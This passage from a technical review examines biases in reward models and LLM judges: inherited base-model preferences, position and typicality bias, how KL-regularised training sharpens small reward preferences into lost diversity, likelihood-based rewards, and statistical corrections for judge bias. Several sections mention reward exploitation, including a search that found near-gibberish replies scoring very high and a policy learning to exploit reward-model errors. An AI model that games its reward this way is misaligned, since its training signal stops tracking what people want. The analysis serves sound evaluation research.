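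In two other comparisons, training on more than 100,000 pairs did not close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 pairs. Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of a published design, the Generalizable Reward Model, also differed widely after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That design is meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its preferences too.

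These experiments are strong evidence that a reward model inherits preferences from its base model, because only the base model differed. These preferences are connected to a word's probability as an answer to a particular question, not simply to how often the word occurs. The training runs show one way that knowledge of frequency could reach a reward model, but they don't show that it did.

### Full-length answers

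The same inheritance appears, but more weakly, when reward models score ordinary answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the benchmark that supplied the ten reward models, includes a test with 977 prompts and answers from eight language models. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a set of openly trained models) scored all the answers. These reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks and compared the ranks.

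Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from closely related ones, slightly higher than the other groups did. Every group judged the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this. The preference remained when the researchers separated the reward models by the preference data they were trained on. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's did, which is unsurprising because Tulu's data includes answers written by Tulu itself.

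Pretraining cannot explain all of this. The Tulu models in the test are further-trained versions of Llama 3.1, so Tulu and Llama share their pretraining and the knowledge of word frequencies that came from it. Yet Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based reward models did. Tulu's further training must have contributed, by changing either which text is familiar to the model or its standards for a good answer.

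### Position effects without a verdict

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't favour the first of two candidates as a pairwise judge can. But its rewards could still depend on the order of options listed in a user's question. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models: three from Skywork's newer series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

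In one test, the question listed four options from A to D, and each reply gave an option's letter and text. The researchers put the correct option in each position and measured how often its reply got the highest reward. The table shows the standard deviation of this accuracy across the positions, in percentage points. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, PlausibleQA has factual questions with believable wrong answers, and BigBench is a mixture of tasks.

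| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Fein and colleagues give the range as 2 to 28%, but the lowest figure is 0.8%. DeBERTa had a large bias towards the last option. The four newer models were biased towards the first option over the last, and their bias varied a good deal by subject but was smallest on MMLU for all four.

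In this test the letter is part of the reply being scored, so a prior for the letter A could raise the reward for the first option. A second test removed the letters, listed the options in a sentence, separated by commas, and used the text of one option as the reply. On GSM8K, accuracy still differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions for Skywork-Llama-8B and by 18.2 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, so those two models respond to position itself.

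For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the difference between the first and last positions was only 4.4 points. With letters, its standard deviation of 17.2 means that its best and worst positions must have been at least 30 points apart. The letters may therefore have contributed to this model's bias, although the second test also changed the format and compared only two positions. Neither test relates the bias to how common the letters are, and the opposite preferences of DeBERTa and the newer models give no reason to think frequency is responsible. (The researchers could reduce some of these effects by removing directions from the reward models' internal activations.)

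### Rewards for one model's style

The study by Fein and colleagues also asks whether reward models favour text that a particular language model finds likely. The obvious measure is the text's log-probability under that model, but this mixes two things. Text can be likely because any language model would find it easy to predict, or because it resembles the writing of that model in particular. To separate them, the researchers compared each model with a panel of nine others:

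relative likelihood = (log-probability per byte under model m) − (median log-probability per byte under the other models)

They divided by bytes because the models split text into tokens differently. In an example with invented numbers, a stock phrase has a log-probability of −0.30 per byte under model m and a median of −0.30 under the panel, so its relative likelihood is 0. A more unusual answer has −0.60 under m and −0.80 under the panel, so its relative likelihood is +0.20. The unusual answer is therefore more typical of m, even though the stock phrase is easier for m to predict. If a reward model scored text only by how predictable it was, and each text were equally predictable to every language model, its rewards would not correlate with relative likelihood.

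The measure is meant to subtract any general preference for common wording, so the results provide little evidence about that preference. They concern how familiar the wording is to one model. The researchers calculated the measure for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and correlated it with the rewards. The table shows the correlations for five of the ten language models, and the last row gives the average size of the correlation across all ten.

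| Language model | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

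An average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. The strongest correlations for individual language models, between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, correspond to 4% to 16%.

Inheritance from the base model doesn't explain this pattern well. The two Llama-based reward models respond to Llama's style about as much as the two Qwen-based ones do, with average correlations of 0.15 and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B even has a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) with its own base model, Qwen3-0.6B. All five reward models, including DeBERTa, which has no connection with Qwen, favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Something they share, such as similar preference data, must be responsible.

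Answer quality is another possible explanation. An answer that Qwen2.5-7B predicts better than an older or smaller model does may contain correct reasoning that the other model can't follow, and so deserve a higher reward. The four newer reward models mostly had negative correlations with the old Llama 2 models and with the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, which fits this explanation. The researchers did not control for answer quality.

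Pooling answers to different prompts can also produce a misleading correlation. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so their training doesn't determine how rewards for answers to a mathematics question should compare with rewards for a poem. If a reward model happens to give high scores to mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B predicts mathematics relatively well, rewards will correlate with predictability even if style doesn't affect which of two answers to the same question scores higher. Calculating the correlations separately for each prompt would remove this problem.

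### Is the frequency effect inherited?

These studies establish that rewards depend on more than the preference data. The controlled training runs show that the base model affects rewards, and *RewardBench 2* finds a small effect in the same direction for complete answers. Common words also tend to score higher than rare ones, at least as answers to a negative question, but the studies don't prove that this difference comes from the base model. The inherited preferences that the researchers traced most carefully are about meaning, while the link between frequency and reward could come from pretraining, human labels or shades of meaning that a sentiment score doesn't capture.

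Some of the missing evidence should be easy to get, because the reward models from the controlled runs and the researchers' code for scoring every token are public. Anyone could repeat the frequency regression on the models trained with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. If the preference for common words comes from pretraining, it should weaken as the amount of preference data grows, as the gap over agency and communion did. If it comes from the people who labelled the data, it should hold steady or grow stronger. Further runs could start from an OLMo model and replace the British word counts with counts from OLMo's public training text.

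Even a clear result would apply only to one-word replies. In a full answer, each word's effect on the reward depends on the words around it, and a preference for common words could cancel out or add up. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer replies with very high rewards. One of the highest-scoring replies to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68, more than twice the highest score the same reward model gave any single token when the question was about the greatest thing. The search was designed to exploit the reward model, so its results are weak evidence of how the model scores normal prose, but they show that it can give a very high reward to wording that hardly anyone would write.

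## What happens when a model is trained against such a reward?

The word-frequency regressions suggest that some reward models score common words slightly higher. Training can turn a slight preference in the reward into a large change in what a model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise its average score. With no other constraint, the model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, however narrow its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure comes from the goal of maximising expected reward itself. Developers usually counter this pressure with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model before this stage of training.

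### Why training magnifies small preferences

Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, q(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log [q(y)/p(y)]

Both averages are over answers written by the trained model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

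To find the best q, take two answers, y and y′, and move a tiny amount of probability from y′ to y. The average reward rises in proportion to r(y) − r(y′). The penalty rises in proportion to β times the difference between log [q(y)/p(y)] and log [q(y′)/p(y′)]. At the optimum these two changes must be equal, since otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would help. Rearranging gives

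log [q(y)/q(y′)] = log [p(y)/p(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β

The trained model gives each answer y a probability q(y) proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where p(y) is the reference model's probability and r(y) is the reward. The trained model's log-odds between two answers are therefore the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. If β is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in reward adds 1 to the log-odds.

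Now suppose the reward consists of the answer's true quality u(y) plus α log p(y), a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely. Substituting this into the formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The bonus raises the reference distribution to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. If two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, training without the bonus leaves those probabilities unchanged. With the bonus, if α equals β, the power is 2 and the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 (0.36 and 0.16, rescaled to sum to one). If α is four times β, the power is 5 and they become 0.88 and 0.12.

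*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model could give above zero, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse, the loss of nearly all variety. But the model could still lose nearly all variety if most of those probabilities became tiny, such as one in a million.

### Typicality bias in human preferences

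*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and proposes that the bonus comes from the people who label preference data. It uses the term "typicality bias" for people's tendency to favour familiar text.

To measure it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model. From these averages, they used the Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in predictability to one above it raised an answer's chance of being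 rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

However, one of two correct answers may still be better because it's clearer or more complete, and clear writing is often predictable. The regression also didn't control for length. Longer texts tend to have higher average log-probabilities, and raters may find them more helpful for other reasons.

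The size of the sharpening is also much less certain than these estimates suggest. The theory applies α to the log-probability of a whole answer, but the researchers estimated it from the average per token. For answers of n tokens, the power should therefore be 1 + α/(nβ). With an α of 0.57, a β of 0.1 and answers of 100 tokens, the power is 1.06, compared with 6.7 if α is used directly. A power of 1.06 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.61 and 0.39, while a power of 6.7 turns them into 0.94 and 0.06.

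A power of 1.06 can still matter for long answers. If one 100-token answer averages 0.5 more log-probability per token than another, the bias adds 2.9 to its log-odds. Those log-odds were already 50 under the reference model, so the increase is only about 6%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in a pair than to the rejected one. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across four preference datasets. This test didn't control for quality, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, so the test adds little to the evidence about people.

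The evidence on lost diversity in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models. The paper measures diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between answers to the same prompt. Diversity was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, the technique the paper is named after, brought it back to about 15%. Much of the variety was evidently still in the model, but this doesn't show that typicality bias had suppressed it. Diversity had already fallen substantially during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no preference labels. A direct test would be to remove the bias from a preference dataset, retrain the model and check whether the variety returned.

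### Other ways to lose variety

More recent work shows that the training examples themselves can narrow a model's output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training on 15 tasks. The Think version first imitates reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version starts from the Think model and continues on examples from more varied sources. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows changes in the variety of meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

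| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference data. The further supervised fine-tuning for Instruct restored a median of 40% of what Think had lost, so fine-tuning can also increase variety when the data is broader.

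RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety without any KL penalty. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because its training probably stopped far short of the optimum. Rewards that depend only on whether an answer passes a check also don't favor one correct answer over another. RL-Zero was much less accurate than Think, though, solving 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with Think's 93%.

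Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on instruction-following, about 60% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In creative writing, where no answer is wrong, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety in meaning, yet Think's vocabulary became more varied. Training that only sharpened the reference distribution should have reduced both kinds of variety.

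Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also point to SFT. They had models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories, then measured the variety of locations, genres, character names and five other features. Variety increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in instruction-tuned ones. In their own SFT runs, variety fell as the number of training examples grew. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow training data more closely.

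A small set of post-training texts can make a name typical of a model, even if the name isn't common in pretraining or popular with raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when all the options should have been equally likely. Raising the reference model's probabilities to a power could produce this only if they were already uneven, because equal probabilities stay equal at any power.

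Models can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people. In the earlier example, two draws from 0.6 and 0.4 match 52% of the time, and two draws from 0.88 and 0.12 match 79% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5. On survey questions, three of the four models tested started with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where the paper measures similarity instead of exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people did.

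Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that more examples reduced variety, because supervised fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training data. Survey answers from thousands of people are much more varied than a typical instruction dataset.

A model can also lose variety in its own writing without becoming a more biased judge. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell at every stage of OLMo-2's post-training. But the stage-by-stage study of writers and judges found little change in the same family's preference for predictable stories.

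### When several answers are equally good

Typicality is only one possible tie-breaker. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers 0.5 higher for any consistent reason, and β is 0.1, training adds 5 to that answer's log-odds, which turns an even split into 99.3% to 0.7%.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined how evaluators treat such answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts from real users, and 25 human judgements of each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with the perplexities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three kinds of score agreed less well with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

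Part of the drop in correlation is inevitable when the answers are similar in quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and an unbiased judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's scores then correlate with quality at 0.89. Among answers whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.51. Splitting the 25 raters into two groups and comparing their scores would show how well people agree on the same answers, and therefore how much of the drop is specific to models.

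Random errors like these still matter in training. A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so the language model can learn to exploit an error just as it learns to exploit a real difference. But the experiment doesn't show that reward models break ties in favour of predictable text. Researchers could test this with the existing data, which includes perplexities and rewards for the same answers.

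Jiang and colleagues also found that models' answers were very similar. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different prompts. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, while a smaller group of answers used weaving. The study did not determine whether pretraining, post-training or shared synthetic data causes this similarity.

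### Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

Some training methods use probability as the reward on purpose. They need a question with a known reference answer, such as a textbook solution. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. No program or judge has to check the answer.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds its reward from the average probability of the reference answer's tokens. An average is less sensitive than a product to one unexpected token. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Replacing the average with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

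RLPR then subtracts the average probability of the same answer without any reasoning:

reward = average probability with reasoning − average probability without it

The reward is the answer's probability with the reasoning minus its probability without it, and negative results are set to zero. This subtraction resembles PMI, with the reasoning in place of the question. If reasoning raises the probability of a common answer from 0.70 to 0.75, the reward is 0.05, and if it raises that of a rarer answer from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward is 0.30.

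RLPR uses a difference between probabilities where PMI uses the logarithm of their ratio, so the two diverge for very unlikely answers. An increase in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 0.009 under RLPR, less than either of the other examples, but 2.3 under PMI, more than both.

The subtraction also does less than it seems to, because the probability without reasoning is the same for every response to a given question. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each response with the average for its question, which cancels any constant. With these methods, the subtraction matters only if negative rewards are set to zero or questions are filtered by their rewards. Removing the subtraction lowered scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, so it appears to help, but the gain may have little to do with correcting for common answers. Each question has only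 one reference answer, so that answer's frequency can't give it an advantage over another candidate, as it can in multiple-choice questions.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 on MATH, which has short answers, and on a set of long mathematical proofs. The perplexities are for the reference answers, so lower is better.

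| Reward or training | MATH, most likely answer correct | MATH, sampled answer correct | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Reasoning on proofs, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if not | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
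| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| SFT without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards gave similar accuracy when the model used its most likely answer. The log-probability reward did worse with sampled answers but gave much better perplexity. Rewards based on plain probability barely differ between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of the right answer, but the log-probability reward heavily penalises very low chances, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer.

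The plain probability reward failed on proofs because long answers have tiny probabilities. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.55 makes the answer nearly 200 million times as likely, but the reward is still almost zero. The log-probability rises from −139 to −120, a change large enough to train on.

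Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only log-probability rewards work well in every setting. However, average token probability, the RLPR-style reward without the subtraction, did almost as well on proofs. Models trained on proofs with either reward nearly stopped reasoning and only matched SFT. In the original model, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, which may have pushed training towards short reasoning.

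### The log-ratio reward in DPO

DPO also uses probabilities as rewards, but it measures them against a reference model. Solving the earlier formula for the reward gives β log [q(y)/p(y)] plus a constant, the log ratio behind Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama. The constant makes no difference to comparisons between answers, so DPO can train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model:

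loss = −log σ(β log [q(chosen)/p(chosen)] − β log [q(rejected)/p(rejected)])

The implicit reward is β log(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities a model gives an answer before and after training. Like pointwise mutual information (PMI), it corrects for how probable the answer already was. If a stock phrase has a probability of 0.30 before and after training, its implicit reward is 0. An unusual phrase that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 gets 0.69β, although scoring by q alone would still favour the stock phrase.

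The division does not remove the typicality bias that comes from the preference labels, so DPO learns that bias along with the labellers' other preferences. In the example with a power of 2, training moved two equally good answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. Their log ratios are 0.14 and −0.26, so the implicit reward is 0.41β higher for the more typical answer. This equals the difference between the two answers in the labels' bonus, α log p(y), because α equals β here.

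The reference model's prior also still affects the trained model's outputs, even though it cancels in the implicit reward. Suppose developers use DPO to train a judge whose reference model favours the letter B by 0.5 in log-odds. When the implicit reward is equal for both letters, the judge still chooses B 62% of the time. If the implicit reward is 0.2 higher for A and β is 0.1, training adds 2 to the log-odds for A. This brings them to 1.5, so the judge chooses A 82% of the time, compared with 88% if the reference model had given both letters equal probability.

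## Can a judge's bias be separated from real quality?

Averaging verdicts over both answer orders separates a judge's preference for a position from its preference for an answer, but it can't isolate a bias towards length or familiar phrasing. Researchers often add such features to a statistical model of the verdicts and estimate their effect. In July 2026, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proved that pairwise verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate this effect if each answer has its own quality score.

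### Why quality and bias can trade places

The usual approach extends the Bradley-Terry model. Let θ be an answer's quality and x a surface feature, such as elaboration (1 if the answer is elaborated, 0 if it is terse). The log-odds that the judge chooses the first answer shown are

log-odds = (θ₁ − θ₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ

Here c is the judge's bias towards the feature and κ is its preference for the first position.

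Suppose answer X is elaborated, answer Y is terse, and κ is 0. If the answers are equally good and c is 1, the log-odds for X are 1 and the judge chooses X 73% of the time. The judge chooses X equally often if X is better by 1 and c is 0, or if X is better by 0.6 and c is 0.4.

Comparing more answers doesn't help. Pick any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

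(θ₁ + δx₁ − θ₂ − δx₂) + (c − δ)(x₁ − x₂) + κ

The δ terms cancel, leaving the original log-odds. This holds for every pair at once, so a strongly biased judge and an unbiased one can produce the same pattern of verdicts. The verdicts determine only the sum θ + cx, the answer's apparent quality.

Position is different because an evaluator can swap the order of the answers without changing their content. If the judge in the example chooses X 79% of the time when X comes first and 67% when it comes second, κ must be about 0.3. Changing θ or c could not produce that difference.

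The researchers also checked the result on 48 sets of verdicts from four open judges. For each set, they fixed c at several values, re-estimated everything else for each value, and measured how well the model fitted. Within every set, the fit was the same for all values of c, even though the largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the experiment shows little more than that real data behave as expected.

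### Where the estimates come from

Statistical software still returns a single value for c, because analysts usually add an assumption that qualities and biases are close to zero. With that assumption, the estimate is

ĉ = λN Cov(φ, x) / [λN Var(x) + 1/τ²]

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² set the strength of the assumption for quality and for bias. The study used λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1. With 30 answers, half of them elaborated, Var(x) is 0.25, and the estimate works out at 7.5/7.6, or 99%, of the average gap in apparent quality between elaborated and terse answers. The correction therefore attributes nearly the whole gap to bias. It would do the same for a perfectly fair judge if the elaborated answers really were better.

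Some analyses avoid the ambiguity by giving each language model, instead of each answer, one quality score. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. Because one model's answers vary in length, they could estimate a coefficient for length separately from the model's quality score. The estimate was 0.163 per standard deviation of length, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 54%. Katoch and colleagues conclude that the judge prefers longer answers "irrespective of content quality", but their analysis can't show this, because a model's longer answers may also be its better ones and the length coefficient would include that difference.

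### Fifteen judges with and without the correction

The correction can still help when its assumption is true. The paper that contains the proof tests this with answers about the Moon, each built from six statements, some true and some false. An answer's quality is its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. About half the answers also have empty but authoritative-sounding clauses added, and these answers were chosen so that elaboration was almost unrelated to quality.

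Fifteen judges compared every pair in sets of 30 answers, in both orders. The table shows recall (the share of the five fully correct answers that ended up in the top five) and the estimates of c and κ on the log-odds scale. The values of c depend on the assumption, but they are roughly comparable between judges because the same assumption was used for all of them.

| Judge | Sets | Elaboration (c) | First position (κ) | Recall before → after |
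|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 → 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
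| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 → 0.08 |

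The five cheap judges at the top gained 0.20 to 0.32. The gains were statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, because the other three had too few sets for the test to reach significance. Voting over both orders did not improve these five judges on average.

The frontier judges found all five correct answers without help, so they had no room to improve. They may still have been biased, but any bias was too weak to lift a flawed answer above a correct one in this task. DeepSeek-Coder could hardly tell true statements from false ones, and correcting for bias can't supply that ability.

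These gains also depend on elaboration being unrelated to quality, which the researchers had arranged. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the feature rose. It became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. Even when the correlation was zero, correcting a simulated judge with no bias lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

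The same harm appeared in real data. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers, recall fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail. Some of the drop could reflect less agreement with GPT-4's bias rather than worse judgment of quality.

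### A small set of trusted labels

One remedy is to collect trusted verdicts on a few pairs and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the original ranking does.

The researchers tested this rule on 60 sets of answers and drew the trusted pairs 100 times for each set. With five trusted pairs, the rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, though 60 sets are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 6%.

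In sets where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. Average recall in those sets was 0.76 with 40 labels, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been applied. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons, but one decision about whether to apply the correction can be reused for many similar sets.

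Trusted labels can also supply the missing information directly. LLMBar is a benchmark with human verdicts in which some of the worse answers are superficially attractive. In one subset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the human verdicts, raised the judge's accuracy on this subset from 58% to 86%. The correction made almost no difference on ordinary pairs.

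A strong model is a poor source of trusted labels if it shares the judge's bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as verbosity, that sway several judges at once. This can reduce correlated errors, but a factor that all judges respond to could still be either bias or quality.

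Human labels are safer, but an evaluator needs enough of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for a related method that combines them with a judge's scores. Removing a judge's average error is weak evidence that a correction worked. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), calibration against workers' ratings removed almost all of that error, but so did using a constant in place of the judge's scores.

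### Two versions of the same content

The other remedy changes what the judge compares. The evaluator prepares two versions of each answer with the same content, one terse and one elaborated, and the statistical model gives both versions the same θ. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels and the log-odds are

c(x₁ − x₂) + κ

If X and Y in the earlier example were two versions of one answer, the 79% and 67% would determine both unknowns, giving c = 1 and κ = 0.3. The δ trick would no longer work, because it would have to assign the two versions different qualities.

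The researchers measured how much evidence this design provides about c by comparing the best and worst fits for values of c within 1 of the estimate. The difference in log-likelihood was 10.8 with 8 pairs of versions, 30.8 with 15, 75.3 with 25 and 172.7 with 40. Even a difference of 10.8 means the verdicts were about 49,000 times as likely under the best value of c as under the worst. When the model gave each version its own θ, the same verdicts provided no evidence about c.

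Changing a feature can also show that a correlation is misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), length and style best predicted where two versions of a Gemma judge gave different scores. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps and shortened them by about a third, keeping every technical claim. In a separate test, they removed hedging and emphasis. Neither change had a measurable effect on the gaps, so length and these style features predicted the gaps without causing them.

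The paired design assumes that both versions deserve the same score. It measures how elaboration changes a judge's score, and that change is a bias only if the elaboration adds nothing of value.

### What this means for frequency

The July study manipulated elaboration, so applying it to frequency is an inference, and the gains may not be the same size there. But the proof covers any fixed feature of a text, so x could also be the text's average word frequency or its perplexity for the judge.

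Bias toward option letters is the easiest to separate from quality, because an evaluator can reassign the letters without changing the answers. If the evaluator varies letters and positions separately, they can determine the judge's preference for each from its verdicts.

A text's predictability is much harder to separate from its quality. Measures of likelihood bias avoid this problem by using human ratings. Without such ratings, the evaluator needs common and rare wordings of the same content. Having several judges compare the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, could also separate the two if the judges share a standard of quality, because each text then has several predictability values, one for each judge.

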